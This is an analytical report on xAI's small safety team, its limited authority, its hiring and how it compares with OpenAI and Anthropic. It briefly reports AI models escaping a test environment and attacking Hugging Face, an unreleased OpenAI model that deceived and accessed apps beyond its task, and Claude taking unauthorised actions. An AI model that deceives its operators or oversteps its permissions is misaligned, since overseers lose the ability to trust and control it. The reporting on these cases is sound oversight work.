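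The project Kim showed Musk in September 2025 was a study of Grok's political and racial bias. Musk had complained for years about political bias in chatbots, so this was probably the safety work he was most likely to welcome. We can infer little from his interest in it about how he would have received a proposal to block edits of women's photographs. In the one account of him discussing restrictions on images, a CNN source said he was "really unhappy" about them.

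The witnesses also saw different periods. Kim's knowledge stops in September 2025, while Field's sources stayed longer, one of them into 2026. The meeting about image restrictions took place around December. Musk may have become less patient with safeguards during the autumn.

The statement that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" can't be reconciled with the others. Musk's intervention over Grok Code 1, if it happened, would make it false, and so do the model cards xAI was publishing. It makes more sense as an angry description of Grok's looser limits on sex and insults.

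What happened after Ba left is a rough check on Kim's version. If Ba had been the main obstacle, things should have improved. Testing did continue and the model cards grew longer, which fits, but European and Californian law also put pressure on xAI to do both, so Ba's departure can't be the full explanation. Meanwhile, Musk left safety off the new chart and defended having no safety department on the ground that "everyone's job is safety". Ba may have been an obstacle to testing, but he can't have been the only reason the safety staff had so little authority, because their authority did not noticeably grow after he left.

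If St. Clair is right that Musk has a habit of writing to engineers directly, he bypasses everyone between him and the person editing Grok. A limit that Mu's team had negotiated with Ba could be removed in an afternoon, and the team might learn of it from users.

### How much of each power the safety staff had

#### Staff and computing time

Kim told the New York council that only three of about 200 technical employees worked on safety training in his time at xAI, BKReader reports. This matches the Washington Post's figure of two or three people, but the two figures are not independent if Kim was one of the Post's sources.

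Kim is the only person known to have joined the team in 2025, and he already worked at xAI. He moved to the team full-time because of the MechaHitler scandal. Ba removed him in September, and no public source mentions a replacement.

The team was weak on staff but better equipped with tools. Kim had built Starfleet and later led the creation of Nebula, a system that let researchers inspect a model's behaviour and follow its scores across many evaluations, so staff trying to test Grok didn't have to start from nothing. Neither xAI nor any former employee has said how much computing time the team got. The team seems to have had no way to make its case except to complain to Ba.

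By October 2026 xAI again had a team called a safety team. At the council hearing, Menin said that Grok had made a sexualised image of her within seconds. Castillo Madrid replied that her safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026), which drew on the council's news release. Looking into specific instances is trust and safety work, and it requires far less authority than changing the model so that the next such request fails.

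#### Requiring a test

Safety staff could run tests. They measured Grok's knowledge of virology and its honesty, and Kim spent months studying racial bias. But there is only weak evidence that they could require a test that someone else opposed. Kim "proposed" stronger biology tests and sought approval for the bias study, which suggests that Kim had to persuade others.

The power to insist on testing a model is the one power that has probably grown since 2025, more because of the law than anything inside the company. Once European rules applied, an engineer could tell a reluctant manager that a test was compulsory. In the Grok Code 1 story, Musk apparently heard that argument and accepted it. xAI's June 2026 framework now commits the company to evaluating a model before release. The power to insist on a test is strongest for the risks that regulators have listed, and it doesn't help an employee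 who is worried about something else.

#### Delaying a release

No public source describes xAI postponing a model because of a safety result. The MechaHitler posts did not delay Grok 4. A delay of a few days could have gone unnoticed outside the company. But former employees have talked to reporters about waivers, audio recordings and office group chats, so if the safety team had stopped a launch, one of them would probably have mentioned it.

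Musk could stop a release, and Ba probably could too until he left. No one below them is known to have had a veto, and the release process, which runs through a group chat, has no obvious step where someone could use one.

The company did restrict Grok after release. In January 2026, for instance, it blocked bikini edits after a public outcry and the start of official investigations. X's safety teams had earlier asked for much the same restriction without success. Someone therefore had the authority to pull a feature, but outsiders had more success than staff in getting that person to use it.

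#### Objecting without dismissal

This depends mostly on Kim's case. For nine months he criticised the company to a man who thought his subject was useless, yet he kept his job, ran a study and got meetings with the head of legal and with Musk. Then he prepared to show his results to the leadership, and Ba dismissed him within days. If his account holds up, people at xAI could complain about safety quite freely until their complaints might change a decision.

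According to Kang, Kim testified in October 2026 that the company had also pressured him to bypass safety features. This claim deserves extra caution because his complaint, filed four months earlier, does not mention such pressure, and his lawyers would have been eager to include it. Kang may have paraphrased him loosely.

Hendrycks's case suggests the same conclusion as Kim's. He was the best-known safety specialist connected with xAI, and he objected to the dismissal twice on the same evening, but his objections changed nothing.

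California law lets a dismissed employee sue, but Kim filed nearly nine months after he lost his access to Grok, and the model went through several versions in that time. Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, complained that AI companies, including xAI, could not answer basic questions about how they protect whistleblowers. A bill that Menin introduced in October would give whistleblowers a share of any fines or penalties that AI companies pay for breaking the law. An engineer in Kim's position would get nothing from it until an authority had investigated the company, proved a violation and collected the money.

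## Recruiting after Grok's public failures

Public outcry led xAI to restrict Grok's image editing in January 2026, after warnings from X's safety staff had failed to. It is less clear whether the outcry also led xAI to hire more safety staff. The company advertised many safety jobs in 2025 and 2026, but no public source names anyone who joined from outside to fill one.

xAI was also looking for safety staff before Grok's worst failures. By October 2024 the job site Epicareer was carrying *AI Safety Engineer*, an advertisement for an xAI job whose first listed duty was to identify Grok's safety shortcomings. On 17 March 2025 xAI advertised *Member of Technical Staff, Product Safety* (2025), a job building and testing safety models for text and images, at $180,000 to $440,000 a year. An advertisement that followed a failure might therefore have appeared even without that failure.

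### May 2025: the monitoring team

xAI made its clearest staffing promise after the "white genocide" replies. In its statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes at length, it said it was "putting in place a 24/7 monitoring team". The team would deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed. xAI didn't say how many people would be on it, when it would start, or whether they would be new staff.

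Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five with holidays and illness. The whole AI safety team had two or three people, so either the monitors came from somewhere else, perhaps from the AI tutors or X's moderators, or xAI relied on engineers being on call. Grok told users that a whole team was now watching it around the clock, but it was joking about xAI's press statement, and its reply is not evidence that the team existed.

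xAI is not known to have advertised a monitoring job between the May and July incidents, and no public source names anyone who joined or left its safety staff in that time.

Sixteen members of Congress wrote to Musk on 21 July that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office). The safety team, if it existed by July, would have seen the trope by reading even a small sample of Grok's replies that night.

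The members of Congress asked xAI to tell them by 11 August which checks on prompt changes it had introduced since May. They didn't ask about the monitoring team. No public reply to the letter is known.

### July 2025: one transfer and two advertisements

After the MechaHitler posts, xAI said it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts", according to The Daily Beast's *Musk's Hitler-Loving Chatbot Maker Hit by Exodus of Top Staff*. There is no record of xAI promising to hire anyone.

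The only known addition to the AI safety team was Devin Kim's transfer that month.

By 14 August xAI was also advertising for a specialist in catastrophic misuse, in a listing preserved on FindRoles as *AI Engineer Safety Security*. The recruit might work on chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks or new kinds of jailbreak. But xAI may have written the advertisement before Grok's antisemitic posts in July. The company was also about to publish its Risk Management Framework, with new commitments on these weapons, and that plan explains the job at least as well as the posts do.

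Another job, *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)*, was more relevant to the July failure. xAI wanted someone to measure Grok's tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, which means telling people what they seem to want to hear. A chatbot that adopts the views of extremists in a thread has roughly this last problem. The job also involved writing and enforcing consistent rules on behaviour across Grok's products. It isn't known when xAI first advertised the job, but the company had stopped taking applications by 14 December.

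xAI may have filled the job, or it may have dropped the search because the people who would have managed the new hire had left. According to the public record, one person moved into safety work from July to December, while four (Kim, Mu, Stark and Chen) left safety or closely related jobs.

### January 2026: a recruiting push with older advertisements

The best evidence that a failure led to recruiting is a Washington Post report by Siddiqui and colleagues that xAI "made a push to recruit more people to the AI safety team" after the undressing scandal. They mentioned postings for new safety jobs and for a manager to deal with law enforcement, but did not say how many people xAI wanted or whether it had hired any.

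However, the jobs they described were older than the scandal. The line they quoted about building models to detect "violative content in areas like abuse, spam, and child safety" appears in xAI's *Machine Learning Engineer, Safety*, which a job site was already showing as reposted in early November 2025. xAI had used nearly the same text on 14 October under another title, *Member of Technical Staff, Safety Post Training* (2025). The law enforcement job, *Manager, Law Enforcement Response Team* (2025), dates from 20 December, several days before the wave of images began.

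The Post could still be right about a recruiting push. Job sites show xAI relisting the product safety job on 26 January 2026 and the machine learning job around 30 January. Sites sometimes refresh dates automatically, so two relistings in a week are only modest evidence of a push. But a company in a hurry would naturally start with vacancies it had already approved, and recruiters can work harder to fill an old vacancy without changing the advertisement.

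A bigger difficulty is that the Post wrote about the AI safety team, which worked on catastrophic misuse, but quoted an advertisement for the "Applied Safety" team, which enforces X's terms of service against abuse, spam and fraud. Someone hired for that job would have been useful in January, since it includes child safety, but would not have tested whether Grok would help users with weapons.

The misuse job was probably closed by then. In mid-January, Jobright showed *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* as a day-old listing but also marked it closed. xAI may have reopened the job briefly, or Jobright may have picked up an old page. A copy on an investor's job board, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)*, no longer accepts applications either.

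X's January announcements were about which pictures Grok would refuse to make, and no staffing promise is known from that month. Meanwhile, xAI kept losing people. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two co-founders and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks. Most were not safety staff, but one of the co-founders was Ba.

### What the advertised jobs involve

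The job titles don't describe the work well. The duties in the October advertisement were those of a content enforcement engineer, although its title included "Post Training", which suggests changing how the model behaves. The job of Safety Operations manager in Bastrop, Texas, is trust and safety work with some training of Grok. The manager leads analysts who act on posts that break the rules, process appeals, and label examples so that Grok can enforce the rules itself. xAI nevertheless wrote that the manager would help by "minimizing existential risks", a phrase that normally refers to threats to humanity's survival.

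xAI advertised for a safety operations manager on 26 March 2026, according to a job site's copy, *Manager Safety Operations Analyst*, and has since closed the advertisement. The manager had to work either Tuesday to Saturday or Sunday to Thursday, so two managers on different shifts would cover the whole week. This is the closest any of the advertisements comes to the round-the-clock monitoring xAI had promised ten months earlier. But xAI didn't mention night work or watching Grok's answers for sudden faults, and described the job as enforcing the rules on X and Grok.

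On 3 April xAI advertised *Senior Analyst - Safety Operations (CSE)* (2026), a job on child sexual exploitation. It paid $43.75 to $62.50 an hour, or about $91,000 to $130,000 a year for full-time work. The analyst had to know how to spot grooming and AI-generated abuse images, and what the law requires companies to report. This job addresses the January failure more directly than any of the others. If Oregon is right that at least nine in ten of xAI's reports lacked information investigators needed, one good analyst might have improved those reports substantially.

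The law enforcement manager runs a global team that handles police and court requests for user data, joins an on-call rota for emergencies, and may testify as a witness. Such a team helps the police find people who make abusive pictures with Grok, but only after the pictures exist.

Engineers on image safety can act earlier. On 1 June, about five months after the scandal, xAI advertised a product safety job on the team that makes Imagine (SpaceXSI, *Member of Technical Staff - Imagine Safety*, 2026). The engineer builds filters for images, video and audio, measures how often harmful material gets through, and responds to incidents. Putting the engineer on the product team fits Musk's view that safety should be everyone's job, and it lets the engineer fix a fault without first finding the right team. It also means the engineer probably answers to people who want Imagine to grow.

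A near copy, SpaceXSI's *Software Engineer, Imagine Safety*, was still open on 9 November, but its top salary was $225,000, down from $440,000. In June, applicants needed experience building safety or moderation systems for large consumer products. By November that experience was only preferred, and two years of ordinary software engineering was enough. xAI may have filled the senior job and wanted a junior colleague for that person. It may equally have failed to find anyone with the experience and lowered its requirements.

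Recruiting for trust and safety jobs continued through the summer. SpaceXAI advertised *Quality Program Lead, X Safety* (2026) on 24 July and *Analyst, Law Enforcement Response Team* (2026) in Bastrop on 4 August, then advertised the analyst job in Singapore a day later. For *Program Manager, Harmful Activity* (2026), posted on 18 August, xAI wanted someone to set targets for automatic detection, handle the difficult cases left over and write the team's operating standards. In the November 2025 advertisement, xAI had wanted a safety engineer who would "prioritize impactful code over documentation". The greater emphasis on documentation is probably an improvement, especially with several regulators asking how decisions were made.

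| Job | First known date | Kind of work | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety engineer | By October 2024 | General model safety | Not known |
| Product safety engineer | 17 March 2025 | Product safety | Relisted 26 January 2026 |
| Safety (Security) | By 14 August 2025 | Catastrophic misuse, jailbreaks | Closed |
| Safety (Alignment) | By 14 December 2025 | Evaluation and post-training | Closed |
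| Machine learning engineer, Applied Safety | 14 October 2025 | Trust and safety | Relisted about 30 January 2026 |
| Law enforcement response manager | 20 December 2025 | Trust and safety | Still listed 2 May 2026 |
| Safety Operations manager | 26 March 2026 | Trust and safety | Closed |
| Child sexual exploitation analyst | 3 April 2026 | Trust and safety | Not known |
| Imagine Safety engineer | 1 June 2026 | Product safety | Similar job open 9 November 2026 |
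| Evals engineer | 22 July 2026 | General evaluation | Not known |
| Quality lead, police response analysts, harmful activity manager | 24 July to 18 August 2026 | Trust and safety | Not known |

Only one of these job advertisements mentions catastrophic misuse, and no advertisement for that job is known from after January 2026. The closest later advertisement is SpaceXAI's *Software Engineer - Evals* (2026), for a team that builds tests that track a model's abilities during training, help clean up data and explain why AI agents fail. It mentions safety as only one of the qualities to test, along with helpfulness and truthfulness, though an engineer there could certainly run a virology test.

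The advertisements are therefore consistent with xAI responding to the image scandal by looking for people to filter pictures, remove posts and answer the police, the jobs that had visibly gone wrong. We can learn much less from the advertisements about the team that worked on weapons.

### From an advertisement to a larger team

An advertisement shows only that xAI was willing to consider applicants. Applicants for the misuse job had a 15-minute call and four more interviews, including a coding test and a presentation to the team. xAI aimed to finish the main round within a week, but a good candidate could fail it, or pass and take another job. When a listing closes, outsiders can't tell whether xAI hired someone, cancelled the job or renamed it.

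Counting xAI's safety openings is especially unreliable because the company renames them. The Applied Safety text appeared under three titles: "Safety Post Training", "Machine Learning Engineer, Safety" and, in a listing that is now closed, "Member of Technical Staff, Safety". Counting titles would give three jobs where there may have been one. But two of the three versions gave the location as Palo Alto at the top and Manila further down. Either somebody pasted the wrong text, or xAI wanted people in both places.

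One advertisement can also cover several hires. xAI invited everyone from new graduates to senior engineers to apply to the evals team, and listed three cities for the later Imagine job. But it was still advertising for the law enforcement manager on 2 May, more than four months after first listing the job. xAI wanted someone with at least ten years' relevant experience who could work in Bastrop, so it may have struggled to find anyone.

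Even actual hires don't necessarily mean that the AI safety team grew. Of its three known members in August 2025, at most one, Pan, remained by January 2026. xAI would have needed two recruits just to return the team to its August size, or three if Pan had also left.

The advertisements can also understate xAI's recruiting, because companies hire through personal contacts and move people between jobs. Kim's transfer in July 2025 needed no public advertisement, and after February 2026 xAI could borrow engineers from SpaceX. So the lack of a recent advertisement for misuse testers is only weak evidence that xAI has none.

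### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX's share sale gave it a legal reason to discuss Grok's problems. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that, in its filing of 20 May 2026, SpaceX warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. This was relatively candid, because SpaceX attributed some of the risk to features it had chosen to sell.

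It had also set aside more than $500 million for possible losses in lawsuits, partly because of complaints about sexualised images. The money also covers copyright and data privacy disputes, according to TechRepublic's *Historic SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink, AI, and Mars Ambitions*, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is for Grok's images. Even a tenth of the total would pay more than 100 engineers for a year at the top salary in the June Imagine advertisement. The cost of a few more salaries was probably not the main reason xAI's safety staff stayed small.

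Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SpaceX warned it was still making "changes in personnel" and restructuring its AI business. That warning covers the whole AI business and could equally mean hiring or departures. If SpaceX has told investors how many people work on AI safety, the press does not seem to have reported it.

Investors who want a larger safety team can do little to get one. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, states that Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes after the share sale, including the election of a majority of the board.

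## Safety staffing at rival developers

AI companies have no standard size for a safety team, so xAI's two or three people are best judged against the numbers at its competitors. Two published figures for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, seem to contradict each other. In February 2026, Siddiqui and colleagues wrote that "dozens" of people worked on similar teams at OpenAI or other rivals. That spring, Zico Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that about 200 people worked on safety there. Kolter is a Carnegie Mellon professor who became chair of the safety committee of OpenAI's board in 2024. Hayden Field reported his testimony in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a short post on The Verge's live blog of the trial, which Field kept with Lopatto.

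### "Dozens" and "about 200"

The two figures count different people. The Post was comparing teams that work on catastrophic misuse. Kolter was adding up everyone at OpenAI whose job is some kind of safety, and he went through the groups one by one. Each has a rough equivalent at xAI in 2025:

| OpenAI group | Its work | Closest equivalent at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Vincent Stark's product safety group and part of the AI safety team |
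| Preparedness | The company's framework for catastrophic risks | AI safety team |
| Alignment | Training models to "align with human values" | Alex Chen's model behaviour group and part of the AI safety team |
| Model policy | The model spec, a document on how models should behave | Chen's group |
| Other teams | Investigations | Probably X's trust and safety staff |

xAI's two or three people should therefore be compared with the "dozens" at OpenAI. If "dozens" means at least 24, OpenAI's equivalent teams were at least eight times as large. Comparing the same two or three people with Kolter's figure of 200 gives a ratio of 67 to 100, which is far too high because the 200 includes OpenAI's product safety and policy staff, while xAI's are left out. Counting xAI's safety staff in the same broad sense gives at least five people, so the ratio would be at most 40.

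Neither figure for OpenAI is very precise. The Post relied mainly on former employees of X and xAI, who would have known their own company much better than OpenAI. Kolter was better placed to know and spoke in court, but OpenAI's safety record was under attack, which gave him a reason to count generously. The dates also differ, since the Post was writing about 2025. Both figures could still be right, because OpenAI could quite plausibly have had a team of several dozen within a total of 200.

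### A number from Anthropic that measures something else

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. The moves began in April, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic published the figure, but it is not a count of the company's safety staff.

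These engineers joined people who already did such work, so 150 isn't the size of any team. Most of the work also differed from testing whether a model would help with bioweapons. Security staff keep intruders out and, increasingly, contain the company's own models. The transfer was temporary, but each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

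| Company | Figure | Date | Who is counted | Total staff at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI or other rivals | "Dozens" | 2025 | Teams similar to xAI's AI safety team | Not given | Siddiqui and colleagues |
| OpenAI | About 200 | Spring 2026 | All safety groups | Not given | *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* |
| Anthropic | About 150 | From April 2026 | Product engineers lent to security, reliability and privacy | Roughly 5,000 in June 2026 | Axios |

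Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a brief item on Anthropic's plan to sell shares, gives an approximate total for the company's workforce. By that figure, Anthropic moved about 3 percent of its staff to an emergency effort, so the share doesn't measure the size of a safety department. It is the only share in the table that uses two numbers from the same period.

The Post named no rival except OpenAI, so its "dozens" can't be taken as a figure for Google DeepMind or Meta.

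### Who can hold back a release

OpenAI's written rules give its safety staff a formal role in release decisions, but not the final say. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches "Critical", safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

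The decision has three stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs.
2. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
3. The board's Safety and Security Committee, the one Kolter chairs, oversees these decisions.

A tester at OpenAI who finds a dangerous fault therefore has somewhere to report it. The company's leaders can still go ahead, but to do so they have to reject a recommendation, and the board's committee can ask them why. According to one former employee, xAI made many release decisions in a group chat, where a tester had to speak up in front of Musk.

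Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, pointed out in April 2025 that OpenAI's framework didn't name the members of the advisory group. An OpenAI spokesperson did name the group's head, Sandhini Agarwal, and said that its leadership rotates every year. xAI has never named its "risk owners".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers what European law requires. An older document still sets out the company's own approach, which can go further than the law. By August, OpenAI was rewriting that document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

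OpenAI's reporting lines have become more like xAI's. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. This was the second such merger in less than two years (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Jimmy Ba was responsible for both research and safety at xAI, and had the same conflict of interest. But Glaese has a head of safety below her, and a committee and a board above her are supposed to review the result.

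Anthropic weakened its formal commitment to stop in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy. It withdrew a promise to pause training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its explanation concerned what happens when one developer pauses and the others carry on. That is a serious argument, because a careful company that falls behind has less influence on how the technology develops, but every developer can use it at the same time.

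Final authority at Anthropic rests mainly with its founders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the company's share filing, that they will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of shares. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, meant to hold the company to its public mission, but the founders and employees together can overrule it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not very well suited to AI safety. In this respect Anthropic is more like SpaceX, where Musk controls the outcome of shareholder votes, than its reputation might suggest. The main difference is that several founders at Anthropic would have to agree.

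Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all have safety policies with capability thresholds, as does xAI, according to METR's comparison. A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer promises to take further measures. Who can stop a launch depends on who decides that a model has reached a threshold, not on the threshold alone.

METR also noted that xAI relied on numerical benchmarks much more heavily than most other developers did, which may be connected to the size of its team. One person can run a benchmark and compare the score with a limit, but deciding whether a model could give "meaningful" help to an attacker takes people who know biology or hacking well, preferably more than one, because experts disagree. xAI dropped its public numbers in June 2026, so it now depends more on such judgment than it did when Norman Mu's team wrote the first framework.

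### Two pauses and a cancelled model

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Separately, in August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its framework committed it to pausing development at that point, and it stopped some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused aspects of development over safety.

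OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, states the finding more tentatively, citing preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet the threshold. If the evidence was only preliminary, the company acted before it was sure, as a safety rule should require. But the pause was short, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

Anthropic first said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Thirteen days after reporting that response, Axios reported that Anthropic had also paused some training because Claude had taken unauthorised actions. Product teams stopped work on new features, and researchers who normally worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, switched to safeguards and security. Anthropic had already withdrawn its general promise to pause, and outsiders can't predict from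 its current policy when it would do so again.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

The clearest case of a company holding back a release came a few weeks later. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its task without checking back for instructions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,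 cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

An AI agent that works alone for hours has many chances to exceed its instructions, mostly while nobody is watching. The test results therefore bore directly on the model's main purpose. They also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to drop it, since business customers won't want software that deceives its owner and opens applications without permission. OpenAI had released three other models that month, so dropping this one was easier than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell.

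Even with those qualifications, OpenAI cancelled a planned launch after its tests gave a bad result. No public source describes anything like that at xAI. Jain's role in explaining the decision suggests that the safety team's findings influenced it, although it doesn't prove that she could have stopped the release against the wishes of Glaese or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

### Why headcount is a poor measure of safety

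The cancellation came about two months after OpenAI reorganised its safety work in ways that many people saw as a retreat. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both accounts. The two accounts agree that OpenAI now has separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The accounts differ mainly on whether to call this a team.

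Nobody appears to have lost a job in the reorganisation, so the headcount would have stayed the same. Constantin objected that no single team now has the whole picture. That would matter if, for example, a model's hacking ability and its ability to act alone each looked tolerable, but the combination was dangerous. Jain can presumably put the results together, but she has many other things to do.

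Counting teams is no better, because a reader who relied on names alone would conclude that OpenAI's preparedness team had closed, reopened and closed again. In April 2025 OpenAI told Obsolete that it had already distributed its preparedness work among several teams. A year later Kolter listed a preparedness team in court, and a few months after that the Financial Times reported that the team had closed.

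Some of OpenAI's changes were losses for safety. It closed its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people, in May 2024, and its AGI Readiness team that October. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) Kolter said other teams were doing some of that research, which implies that they weren't doing all of it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the readiness team, left OpenAI after the team closed. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports court testimony that the push to sell products had compromised the company's commitment to safety. Such evidence could clearly help Musk's side. About three months earlier, Musk had defended xAI's lack of a safety department.

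A team also needs resources and influence. Obsolete cites earlier reporting that OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Aleksander Mądry, who led Preparedness until July 2024, was at one point the only person in a safety role with any power. If that is right, OpenAI's many safety staff had almost no authority, which is close to what Kim alleges about xAI's much smaller team.

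A safety team's capacity depends on its time as much as its size. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its models from months to days. OpenAI replied that its practices were still rigorous and that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair. Thirty testers with one working week have 150 person-days, the same as three testers with ten weeks. Extra staff also can't speed up some work, such as a month-long laboratory trial with volunteers.

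Companies with far more staff than xAI have also failed to do things a small team could do. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing a report that described the tool as a frontier model. Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro the same spring. These lapses resemble xAI's 42-day delay in publishing the Grok 4 model card, and a shortage of staff is unlikely to explain them.

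METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is further evidence that staff numbers don't guarantee good results. Although Anthropic lent 150 engineers to security, METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because the safeguards were good. It also thought, from examples left out of the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

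But such failures don't necessarily justify a small team, since a company that hardly tests for deception will report very little of it. Altman could say in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" because people had looked for it. METR could make its criticism because Anthropic had written a detailed report and let outsiders examine it. If xAI has had fewer such embarrassments, that may only be because few people were looking.

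A product decision explains more of xAI's image scandal than staffing does. One person with enough authority can decide to limit the editing of pictures of real people, although maintaining the limit takes engineers. The biggest AI companies had usually set strict limits. David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other AI service that alters images. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta until 2023, said that rivals had begun to relax their limits too.

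### What a very small team still cannot do

Headcount is little help in comparing the safety of 200 people with that of 150, but a team of two or three is too small to do some of the work. OpenAI has one leader for each of three areas of catastrophic risk. Those leaders alone would fill a team the size of xAI's in 2025, leaving nobody to run tests.

A small team will also struggle to keep up with releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, while testing GPT-6.1 Astra. If a proper evaluation of one model in one of OpenAI's three areas takes one person a week, four models would take twelve person-weeks. Three people have about thirteen person-weeks in a month, so they would have about one left for training the models to refuse, building filters and writing up the results. xAI releases fewer models in most months, but it also publishes model cards, and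 a bad result takes much longer to deal with than a good one.

Safety work continues after a model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work into containing models during research, testing and monitoring them while employees use them, protecting the public version against misuse, and responding to incidents. Other AI models can do much of the monitoring, and OpenAI has said it is using them more for this, which should make headcounts less informative over time. But people still have to read the alerts. If a monitor flagged 100 out of a million conversations a day, and each took fifteen minutes to check, the checking would take 25 hours, slightly more than three people could do in a full working day.

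Two or three people also cannot easily check one another's work. If one person writes the biology questions, trains the model to refuse them and grades the answers, nobody else is there to notice if the questions are too easy. Outside experts can help, as SecureBio did at xAI, but they see only what the company shows them.

Larger organisations also cope better when people leave. OpenAI replaced its head of Preparedness in July 2024, and his successor had moved to another job by April 2025. Lilian Weng, who had led safety systems, left in November 2024, and her successor, Johannes Heidecke, left after the July 2026 merger. Such turnover is a bad sign, and a former employee told Obsolete that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. Still, OpenAI had enough people left in September to test GPT-6.1 Astra and find the deception. By contrast,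 xAI may have lost half of its AI safety team's experience when Mu left.

A company can borrow people in an emergency, as Anthropic did, and xAI can now draw on SpaceX's engineers. But newcomers need someone to explain the work, divide it up and judge when it is finished. A specialist can probably do that for five or ten engineers while still doing some of their own work. With 150 newcomers, two or three specialists would each supervise at least fifty.
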